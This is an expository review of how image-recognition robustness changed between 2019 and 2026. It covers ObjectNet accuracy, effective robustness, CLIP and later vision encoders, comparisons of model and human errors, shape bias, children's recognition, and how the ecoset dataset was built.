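In 2019, ResNet-152 correctly identified 29% of the objects in ObjectNet's shared classes with a single guess. By 2025, the best models identified 88%. The two tests differ in ways that favor the later models, but the score is still about 80% on a stricter test. Over those years, networks got larger, their designs changed, and their training data grew from 1.28 million ImageNet photographs to billions of web images. Researchers now disagree about what the higher scores mean.

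### More data and larger networks

The first big rise came from Google. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on three collections: ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, the full ImageNet database of 14 million, and JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of about 300 million images. Software had labelled JFT-300M, and about a fifth of its labels were wrong. The networks then trained further on ImageNet so that they would all answer with its categories, which makes these fine-tuned scores. Top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet, without Borji's boxes, was:

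| Network | 1.28 million images | 14 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, standard width | 30.8% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
| 50 layers, three times as wide | 33.7% | 40.3% | 49.1% |
| 101 layers, three times as wide | 34.6% | 44.3% | 54.6% |
| 152 layers, four times as wide | 36.0% | 47.0% | 58.7% |

The largest network gained almost 23 points from the extra data, and the smallest gained less than 7. Testing only the smallest would have suggested that 230 times as much data makes little difference. Too little training can also hide the benefit. When Kolesnikov and colleagues trained a network on the 14 million images with only the computation normally used for ImageNet, it did worse on ImageNet than a network trained on ImageNet alone.

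The largest network's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 81.3% to 87.5%, so the gap between the two tests shrank from about 45 points to 29. With Borji's boxes, its ObjectNet score was 63.8%, or 85.1% with five guesses. Backgrounds also misled it less, and it tended to identify objects correctly even when they were pasted onto unlikely backgrounds.

### Effective robustness

A network's ObjectNet score can rise because the network has become better at recognising photographs in general, or because it loses less accuracy when the photographs change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to separate the two effects in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Of the 204 models they gathered, 78 were ordinary networks, trained on ImageNet with no special measures against distribution shift. They plotted each ordinary network's ObjectNet accuracy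 against its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the classes the two datasets share. The points fell close to a straight line ($r^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

The line is straight only on stretched axes. Going from 50% to 51% is easier than going from 98% to 99%, so Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy $x$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which spreads out the values near 0% and 100%. If $\beta(x)$ is the ObjectNet accuracy that the line predicts for a network with ImageNet accuracy $x$, then

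$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

where the fit supplies $a$ and $b$. The effective robustness of a model is its actual accuracy on the shifted test minus the prediction:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

Suppose the fit gives $a = 1$ and $b = -1.6$, and two new models come along with these invented scores:

| | ImageNet | ImageNet logit | Logit minus 1.6 | Predicted | Actual | Effective robustness |
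|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 2.197 | 0.597 | 64.5% | 64% | −0.5 points |
| Model B | 80% | 1.386 | −0.214 | 44.7% | 60% | 15.3 points |

Model A scores higher than Model B on both tests, but its accuracy on the shifted test is no higher than that of an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy. Model B's accuracy drops unusually little from ImageNet to the shifted test.

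Most techniques for making networks robust did little by this measure. Training against artificial noise and blur, for example, helped with those distortions but generally not with new photographs. New architectures were more accurate but stayed on the same line, which fits the roughly constant gap that Barbu and colleagues had seen.

The main exceptions were some models trained on much larger collections, but their gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a test set built by repeating ImageNet's own procedure, extra data at best cut the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on Google's 300 million images was slightly below the line.

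Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, the smallest containing one image in 32. Accuracy fell as the subsets shrank, but the networks stayed on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. Adding more photographs of the same kind therefore improves accuracy but not effective robustness, at least at these dataset sizes. They concluded that closing the gap would probably take new algorithms as well as a better understanding of training data.

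### CLIP

Less than a year later, OpenAI's CLIP scored far above the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP's two networks, one for images and one for text, which were trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Contrastive training makes the lists similar for an image and its own text, and dissimilar for an image and the text of another image in the batch.

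To classify a photograph, the tester writes a phrase such as "a photo of a chair" for every class, and CLIP picks the phrase whose numerical representation is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. On seven test sets with natural distribution shifts, including ObjectNet, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted images. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large version of CLIP scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 69.9% on ObjectNet.

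OpenAI's researchers then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labelled training photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, about three years' progress at the time, while ObjectNet accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Almost all the effective robustness disappeared, although the image network had not changed. Much of what the classifier learned from ImageNet evidently helped only on ImageNet and its close copies.

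### Scores since CLIP

CLIP's successors have kept its method and enlarged its training set. Google DeepMind trained SigLIP 2 on a collection of 10 billion images. Two months later, *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's model of the same name. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, reported the newest published ObjectNet scores in August 2026.

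All of these are vision encoders, networks that turn an image into features for other programs to use. Chatbots that answer questions about pictures usually contain one. Developers test encoders on ObjectNet either zero-shot or with a linear probe, a single final layer trained on ImageNet while the encoder stays unchanged. The zero-shot figures below come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and the probe figures come from *DINOv3* (2025), which describes an encoder trained on images alone.

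| Encoder | Zero-shot, ImageNet | Zero-shot, ObjectNet | Linear probe, ImageNet | Linear probe, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 83.8% | 82.2% | 87.9% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 85.0% | 88.0% | 89.1% | 78.6% |
| Perception Encoder (largest) | 85.4% | 88.2% | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| MoE-ViE (largest) | 85.1% | 87.0% | – | – |
| DINOv2 | – | – | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | – | – | 88.4% | 79.0% |

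The same encoder scores 8 to 10 points lower on ObjectNet with a linear probe than zero-shot, while its ImageNet score is about 4 points higher. Comparing DINOv3's linear-probe score of 79.0% with SigLIP 2's zero-shot score of 88.0% therefore makes DINOv3 look much weaker, although it is slightly ahead when both are tested with a linear probe. CLIP showed the same pattern in 2021, but part of the drop may come from the number of categories the model chooses from. A probe trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 categories, while a zero-shot test can be limited to the names of ObjectNet's classes. Using those names raised CLIP's score by 2.3 points.

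The strongest encoders now have higher zero-shot accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the two scores cover different classes. The ImageNet score covers all 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds, while Bolya and colleagues test ObjectNet only on the classes it shares with ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues, by contrast, had compared accuracy on the same classes in both datasets. The higher ObjectNet score therefore does not show that objects in unusual poses have become easier to recognize than objects in typical ones. ImageNet's labels also lower the ImageNet score. When people reviewed the ImageNet mistakes of Kolesnikov and colleagues' best network, they clearly preferred the official label to the network's answer in only 19% of cases.

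The probe scores are closer to the 2019 protocol, since the networks tested then also learned their categories from ImageNet. By that standard, top-1 accuracy has risen from ResNet-152's 29% to about 80%. The rise has slowed, however. The best zero-shot score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was still Perception Encoder's, from April 2025. People had scored around 95% on an easier version of the task.

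### Captions or pictures

CLIP differed from earlier networks in so many ways that the reason for its success was unclear. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive method.

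To isolate the effect of the captions, they needed one set of photographs with both captions and class labels. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs from Flickr. The text included the class name for 94% of them. Using the same photographs, they trained one network on the captions by CLIP's method and another on the class labels. Both fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but did not increase effective robustness.

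Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP-like images but removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. Networks trained on it by CLIP's method lie above the ImageNet line. They started with a network trained on the images alone, by matching two altered copies of each picture. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, which gave them 1.7 million labelled images, discarded the captions and trained the network to classify these images. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the same collection. Its effective robustness was also similar.

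The remaining candidates explained CLIP's advantage no better. More than a hundred variations of the test phrases, some with random words added, made no useful difference. Networks trained on ImageNet by contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness, and Taori and colleagues' experiment with parts of ImageNet had already provided evidence against the number of training images as the explanation. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's advantage. In their view, captions matter indirectly, because they let researchers assemble a varied collection without paying anyone to label it.

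The experiment was well designed, but its networks were weak. The one trained on full captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, so the result may not extend to models as accurate as CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. DINOv3 has since strengthened Fang and colleagues' case. It learned without captions, and its ObjectNet score with a linear probe is within about a point of Perception Encoder's. It also beats its predecessor, DINOv2, by almost 13 points, but the network's size and training both changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from data.

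Bolya and colleagues, however, inferred from their experiments that better training technique can improve robustness even when the data stay the same. They kept a set of 2.3 billion images and the amount of computation fixed, and changed the training procedure step by step. Several changes helped more on six robustness tests than on ImageNet alone. Finishing the training on larger images, for instance, added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points to the average across the six tests.

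These gains are in plain accuracy, and a model moving up an unchanged line can show the same pattern. One of the six tests is ImageNet-A, and Taori and colleagues found that among the more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. The change that helped most on ObjectNet, adding 2.4 points, was to crop the training images more heavily, vary their brightness and colour, and mirror some of them. This changes the training procedure, but it works by making the images more varied.

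Zhang and colleagues compared architectures more cleanly by training an ordinary network and one that sends different parts of an image to different specialised subnetworks on the same data. The new design scored 5.4 points higher than the ordinary network on ImageNet and 7.1 points higher on ObjectNet. A larger ordinary network that divided the image more finely gained 12.2 and 24.3 points. Two ordinary networks are too few to establish a good baseline, but these results don't suggest that the new design raised ObjectNet accuracy above its usual trend with ImageNet accuracy. Architecture and technique therefore raise ObjectNet scores, but there is little evidence that they raise effective robustness.

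### Variety or familiarity

The brittleness of networks in 2019 may have been due mostly to a lack of variety in their training images. Networks trained on pictures of chairs from the front, for example, learned to recognise chairs from that angle. Once the training data included enough pictures of chairs from many angles, networks could handle ObjectNet without the redesign that Barbu and colleagues had called for.

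The other reading is that ObjectNet no longer measures how a network handles unfamiliar conditions. A collection of billions of web images must contain many chairs on their sides, in removal firms' photographs, second-hand listings and pictures of untidy rooms. A network trained on such a collection may do well because it has already seen conditions like ObjectNet's.

Copies of the test photographs in the training data are the less likely problem. CLIP can't have trained on them, because its developers assembled their data before ObjectNet's photographs became available. Collections gathered since then could contain them, and their builders depend on the red border and on users obeying the licence to keep them out. But leaked copies seem to have too little effect in this kind of training to explain a rise of 50 points. OpenAI's researchers looked for overlap between CLIP's training images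 and 35 test sets, and the largest boost they could detect was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12% overlap. Kolesnikov and colleagues removed near-copies of their test images from JFT-300M and saw no drastic change.

It is harder to rule out that a model does well on ObjectNet because its training included similar conditions, and measuring effective robustness doesn't help. The line used as the baseline comes from networks trained on images like those in ImageNet's test set but unlike ObjectNet's, whereas CLIP's training data was not built to match either. A network trained on a million ObjectNet-style photographs would also lie far above the line, without having generalised to new conditions. High effective robustness shows that a model depends less on ImageNet's peculiarities than ImageNet-trained networks do, but not that it would cope with a pose missing from its own training.

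CLIP's developers made much the same point against their own model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy test set on which a simple classifier working directly on the pixels does better. The developers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling those digits. They wrote that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness and instead relies on its training collection being large enough to make every test familiar, which they called "a naive assumption".

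The two readings give the same cause for the 2019 drop and differ only on what a network does with varied training images. It might learn something general about how objects look when rotated, or it might store many views. ObjectNet scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities. To test them, researchers could remove every overturned chair from a web-scale collection, keep the overturned tables and stools, train a network on the remaining images, and test it on overturned chairs.

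The training behind CLIP's and SigLIP 2's ObjectNet results is very different from a person's visual experience. CLIP's training went through 12.8 billion images, counting repeats. Viewing them at one per second would take 405 years, and viewing SigLIP 2's 40 billion would take more than 1,200.

### Weiss's objection

Weiss's review, *What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?* (2025), is more critical of the networks than either reading. It draws on experiments that alter images to find out which cues networks use. Changes that people barely notice, such as a few altered pixels or a different background or light, often cause networks to misclassify an image. Yet networks can still classify images after changes that make them hard for people to recognize, such as cutting them into patches and shuffling the pieces. The review concludes that networks have learned relatively low-level cues, which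 work extremely well on internet images but poorly on many others that people classify easily.

The best reply is that this describes the networks of the 2010s better than those of the 2020s. People mostly classify ObjectNet's photographs easily, and the best encoders now name nearly nine in ten of them correctly. Kolesnikov and colleagues' largest network still recognized the object when the background changed. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Perception Encoder also scored 96.5% on ImageNet-R. A network that relied on a few photographic textures could hardly score that high, because ImageNet-R consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, which often lack the texture of real fur or wood.

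The reply shows that the cues current networks use work on far more kinds of image than ImageNet contains, but not that people use the same cues, since web training data also includes many paintings and sculptures.

Some newer evidence also favours Weiss. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested openly available vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on multiple-choice questions with altered pictures. Drastic darkening lowered the scores of nine of these models by an average of 1.6 points, while a slight distortion, like looking through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 other alterations at full strength. That result probably exaggerates the trouble with upside-down objects, because some questions may concern position, which a flip changes, or writing, which it makes hard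 to read. The frosted-glass result is harder to explain away, because people can still see what is in the picture.

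## Comparing the errors of models and people (2018 to 2026)

Two recognition systems can each label 80% of a set of photographs correctly and fail on completely different ones. If a network recognises objects the way people do, it should tend to mislabel the same photographs they do, so researchers compare errors image by image as well as counting them.

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, compared the errors of people, macaques and neural networks. They rendered 24 objects at random positions, sizes and rotations on unrelated backgrounds. Viewers saw each image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it contained. The team collected more than a million answers from 1,472 people and five macaques. They tested ImageNet-trained networks on the same choices, using a simple classifier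 on each network's features.

When the team averaged over all the images of an object, the networks made similar errors to people. They did poorly on the same objects and confused the same pairs, such as camels and dogs. But averaging can hide differences between images of the same object. A network might do well on dogs seen from the side and badly on dogs seen from above, while people do the reverse. The team therefore took 240 images and subtracted each object's average from the scores of its images, which left only how hard each image was compared with others of the same object. They correlated these scores with people's, correcting for noise so that a perfect copy of the human pattern would score 1. A separate group of five people scored 0.96, the monkeys 0.77 and the best network, Inception-v3, 0.62. Squaring these correlations shows that they accounted for 92%, 59% and 38% of the explainable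 variation, respectively.

The team tried sampling the image more as a retina does, changing the classifier, and training the network further on rendered images like those in the test. None of these changes significantly improved the match with people, and training on rendered images alone made it worse. The networks also differed from people in similar ways. Changing the training images altered the pattern of errors more than changing the architecture did. Inception-v3 shared 70% of the variation in its differences from people with ImageNet networks of other designs, but only 57% with copies of itself that had trained further on rendered images.

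### Error consistency

Rajalingham and colleagues needed many answers per image. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that needs only two observers and a record of which images each got right. Two accurate observers will agree on most images even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, so the measure, called error consistency, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If the observers' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

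$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. For two observers at 80% accuracy, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 74% of the images, kappa is 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. With 100 images, this means that each observer misses 20 and they miss seven of the same ones, where chance would give four. If they missed exactly the same 20, kappa would be 1. If they had no errors in common, it would be −0.25.

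Small samples make kappa unreliable. In this example, the number of shared errors would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so seven is not clearly different from four. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about this problem. Kappa also does not depend on what the wrong answers were, so two observers count as agreeing if one calls a stretcher a matchstick and the other calls it a ladder.

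Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, which was eight years old by then. The networks agreed closely with each other. CORnet-S, which its developers had built to resemble the ventral stream and called the best current model of it, scored 0.711 with ResNet-50 and only 0.066 with people. On silhouettes, however, the more accurate ImageNet networks did make more humanlike errors.

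### Shape against texture

The images with mismatched shapes and textures came from an earlier experiment, in which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks relied on shape or texture (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*). In ordinary photographs the two cues agree, since a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. The team used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then chose among 16 categories for each picture. The team told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

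Shape bias is the share of shape-based choices among all the choices that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network sees 100 of these pictures and names the shape 60 times, the texture 20 times and something else 20 times. Its shape bias is 60 / 80, or 0.75. A network that named the shape six times, the texture twice and something else 92 times would also score 0.75, so shape bias does not measure how often an observer recognised either object.

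People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ImageNet puts little pressure on networks to learn shapes. A network limited to patches nine pixels wide, too small to show an object's outline, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

To remove that shortcut, the team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The patch network scored only 10.0% on the result, Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, which suggests that the texture bias came from the photographs more than from the architecture. This ResNet-50 was also more robust to almost every distortion the team tried except blur, but its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after standard training. Stylized images are also unlike what children see as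 they grow up. Training that imitates the development of infant eyesight can also produce shape-based recognition, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

Critics have since questioned what the test measures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the "texture" in these pictures retains colour and pieces of outline. It adds that people answered by choosing icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) likewise gives examples in which the shape of the texture's object is visible. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) treats shape bias as useful but incomplete. It reports a test using the standard pictures, in which the conflicting texture covers the background as well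 as the object. Removing the texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did, even though the networks had learned nothing new about shape.

These objections weaken the claim that a network with a score of 22% bases 78% of its everyday decisions on texture. They affect the comparison with people less, since people saw the same pictures and answered very differently, although the icons may account for some of the difference.

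### Seventeen tests and larger training sets

All of these networks had learned from ImageNet. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models, some trained on up to a billion images, with 90 people who completed 85,120 trials across 17 datasets. Five datasets contained images altered in a single way, such as sketches or silhouettes, and twelve contained images distorted at several strengths, for example by noise or blur. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, a meaningless pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain.

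The gap in accuracy between models and people had nearly closed, with the best models matching or beating people on most of the datasets. The size of the training set made the biggest difference. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, shape-texture conflicts and blurred images, more accurate models made errors that were more like people's, and models with large training sets came closest. On the other twelve datasets, the gap in error consistency remained large, and the more robust models were no closer to people than the rest.

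Part of that remaining gap may come from the measure. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. If a person recognises 80 of 100 images and a model recognises 98, kappa can't exceed 0.15, even if the person also missed the two images the model missed. Models averaged at most about 80% accuracy on the twelve datasets, and the limit is much higher at that level, but those averages include mild distortions that cause few errors.

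Training on more data did not reliably make models' errors more like people's. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall, but its error consistency with them was among the lower scores. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images, had the highest error consistency of any model tested. To test whether CLIP's better labels were the reason, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. The network was no more robust than one trained on the original labels.

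They also found that two copies of the same network, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, agreed less in their errors than two different networks trained on the same images. That fits what Rajalingham and colleagues had found with rendered images. A plausible explanation is that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts.

A high shape bias did not guarantee robustness. Among networks trained on images with tiny changes calculated to cause errors, those with more of this training had a higher shape bias but handled ordinary distortions worse. Turning an image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

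### Giving people less time

When a model beats people in these tests, the people have seen each image for only a fifth of a second. The experimenters showed each image briefly and followed it with a mask to limit the signals that later brain areas send back to earlier ones. This makes the comparison fairer to the networks, because most of them are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the layers once, from pixels to answer. However, it leaves out much of what people can do.

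*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) used viewing time to measure how hard each image is for people. The team, which included several of ObjectNet's makers, took 2,500 photographs each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, in 50 shared classes, and showed them online for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds. Seven people saw each image at each duration and chose among the 50 class names. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of its viewers chose correctly. After discarding faulty images, the team had 200,382 answers for 4,771 photographs.

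ImageNet and ObjectNet were about equally hard for people, and both consisted mostly of easy images. Networks were less accurate on ObjectNet, and the drop was larger for images that people needed more time to recognize. CLIP models came closest to the human pattern. In a laboratory version of the experiment with 200 of the images, people given 10 seconds were nearly always right. This result is more reliable than ObjectNet's original figure of 95%, which came from a small group of annotators. However, Mayo and colleagues had cropped each photograph around the object, so the result doesn't show how well people recognize objects in cluttered scenes.

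Photographs that people needed longer to recognise were also harder for a ResNet-50, which learned them later in training and could be made to misclassify them with smaller alterations.

ObjectNet has no matching photographs of the same objects in ordinary poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of pose, using computer models of 51 objects shown upright and rotated on an empty background. People and machines chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

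| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The drop for the five networks is partly due to the choice of pictures. Ollikka and colleagues picked 45 of the 96 rotated views because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. The five networks averaged 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the rest. In an earlier study, EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups by that failure rate gives an average of about 76%, so rotation alone still lowers these networks' accuracy by more than 20 points, while people with unlimited time lost no accuracy.

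At 40 milliseconds people scored about as badly as the networks, but their errors suggest that a feed-forward network is not a good model of a human glance. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, and people failed on different ones. All the networks took a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, but most people recognised it. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which has the overall shape of a lampshade but a distinctive pattern on its surface.

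Gemini 1.5 Flash was nearly as accurate as people given unlimited time. Its accuracy implies that it made only about two errors, too few to tell whether it recognises rotated objects as people do.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons find that models share some errors with people, but fewer than people share with each other. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced new distortions for testing models trained on web-scale datasets, and reported error consistencies with people of between 0.15 and 0.45. Only one person saw each image, so the study could not measure agreement between people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) did measure it, and found that across several kinds and strengths of distortion, people agreed with each other more than they agreed with almost any model.

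*HumanVQA* (November 2026) tested models on 960 questions about images instead of on naming objects. It compared their errors with the majority answers of two groups: people who had only glimpsed the image and people who knew what to look for. The highest kappa between a model and a group was about 0.4. Among people who knew what to look for, the kappa between one person and the rest of the group was 0.63. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.331 between pairs of people in 2020, because both use a majority as the reference, which smooths out individual mistakes.

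### What children can do

If robust recognition required as many images as the best models use, young children should be much less robust than adults. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. The children saw pictures for 300 milliseconds and pointed to one of 16 icons. Some pictures had scattered black and white specks, some were warped, and some combined one object's shape with another's texture.

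The youngest group, aged four to six, recognised fewer objects than adults even in clean pictures, mostly because they did poorly on certain categories. For example, they named 36% of the clocks, while adults named 97%. But distortion reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion as it reduced adults' accuracy, and they outperformed networks trained on ImageNet. Shape bias was between 0.88 and 0.97 in every age group. On the speckled pictures, error consistency averaged 0.361 between people of different ages and 0.127 between people and models.

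Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a child has seen, which depends on what counts as an image. At 12 waking hours a day, a five-year-old has been awake for about 79 million seconds. One new image a minute would total 1.3 million, about the size of ImageNet. Counting every fixation (a moment when the eyes rest on one spot) as an image, at the team's rate of 2.56 per second for this age, would total about 200 million. Even by this generous count, children aged 13 to 15 had seen 779 million images, while the model closest to them in robustness had processed 7.2 billion, counting repeats.

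The advantage is less clear for younger children. By one way of counting, a network that Kolesnikov and colleagues trained on 14 million photographs needed about as many images as a six- or seven-year-old to become equally robust. Each experiment also included only three adults, and the team used only pictures that at least two adults recognised in earlier studies.

The study makes it unlikely that people need billions of different images to recognise distorted objects. It doesn't show whether the kind of experience people have makes up for the smaller amount. Children see a continuous stream of images, choose where to look and handle what they see, and they start with a visual system shaped by evolution. Huber and colleagues also suggest that dreams and imagination may supply extra training. Comparing children with networks that are already trained can't rule out any of these explanations.

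## Ecoset and its first brain comparisons (2017 to 2021)

Training the same network on two image collections and comparing the results is a cleaner experiment than comparing children with ready-made networks. In *Deep neural networks trained on ecologically relevant categories better explain human IT* (2017), Mehrer, Kietzmann and Kriegeskorte did this with ImageNet and an early version of ecoset, a collection with categories based on everyday language.

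The early version of ecoset had 569,413 images in 578 categories. The team drew a subset of ImageNet with the same number of images and categories and trained a small eight-layer network on each dataset. They then compared both networks with fMRI recordings from 15 people who had looked at 92 objects. The ecoset network matched activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better in every layer except the first, although it was less accurate at its own classification task.

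That result came from a single network per collection. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues later found that networks can develop different features even if only their random starting weights differ (*Individual differences among deep neural network models*, 2020), so a gap between two single networks might be partly due to chance. For the full version of ecoset, published in February 2021, the team trained groups of networks from different starting weights.

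### From subtitles to 565 categories

Mehrer and colleagues wanted categories that matter to people, and used speech as a rough guide to importance. They took word counts from a collection of 51 million words of American film and television subtitles. They also used ratings of how concrete people find each of 40,000 words, on a scale with a maximum of 5. "Bird" scores 5 and "democracy" 1.78. Only nouns with a rating of at least 4 were eligible, and the team ranked them by a frequency-concreteness index (FCI):

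$$\text{FCI} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{f}{f_{\max}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c}{c_{\max}}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the word occurs in the subtitles, $c$ is its concreteness rating, and $f_{\max}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the highest values of $f$ and $c$.

The team went through the 3,500 highest-ranked words by hand. They kept everyday, basic-level words such as "dog", and dropped narrower ones such as "terrier" and broader ones such as "animal". They merged synonyms such as "car" and "automobile", and left out compounds such as "fire truck". They also excluded parts of objects, such as hands, wheels and roofs. A picture of a hand usually also shows a person, and the team wanted to see whether networks would develop units for body parts without labels for them. Two outside researchers checked the selection. Each category also needed at least 700 usable images, which left 565 categories.

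Mehrer (2019), in *Computational models of the human visual cortex*, a doctoral thesis, lists the figures for every category. A few of them show how the index works in practice:

| Category | Times in subtitles | Concreteness | Index | Rank in ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 94,133 | 4.79 | 0.979 | 1 |
| gun | 10,873 | 4.83 | 0.541 | 7 |
| dog | 9,835 | 4.85 | 0.537 | 9 |
| lightbulb | 0 | 5.00 | 0.500 | 125 |
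| chair | 2,511 | 4.58 | 0.471 | 498 |
| hovercraft | 26 | 4.58 | 0.458 | 565 |

"Man" is so much more common than the other words that frequency hardly affects most of the ranking. A difference of 0.01 in the concreteness rating counts as much as 188 extra appearances in the subtitles, so "flyswatter", with two appearances, ranks far above "chair". About 170 of the 565 words occur less than once per million words, among them "oscilloscope", "platypus" and "winterberry". "Lightbulb" has a count of zero, probably because many people write it as two words. Ecoset's categories are therefore better described as very concrete things, including the most talked-about ones, than as the things people talk about most.

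Subtitles are also a skewed record of daily life, since guns come up more than four times as often as chairs in American films and television. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that their sources bias the list towards Western cultures.

### Collecting and cleaning the pictures

About 94% of ecoset's images came from the full ImageNet database. The rest came from the search engine Bing (5.1%) and Flickr (1.4%), where the team searched in English, French, Spanish, Italian and German. A search of ImageNet for "dog" returned 59 synonym sets, and the team kept the 38 that showed actual dogs, leaving out sets such as dog fennel, dog fleas and the blacktail prairie dog.

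To find duplicates, the team shrank the central square of each picture to 128 by 128 pixels, reduced it to a smaller set of numbers and correlated those numbers for every pair of pictures in a category. If the correlation was above 0.975, they treated the two pictures as copies and kept the larger one. They checked all 97,379 images from Bing and Flickr, and 100 random ImageNet pictures from each category. If more than four of the 100 were wrong, they cleaned the whole category by hand. They expect fewer than 4% of the labels in any category to be wrong.

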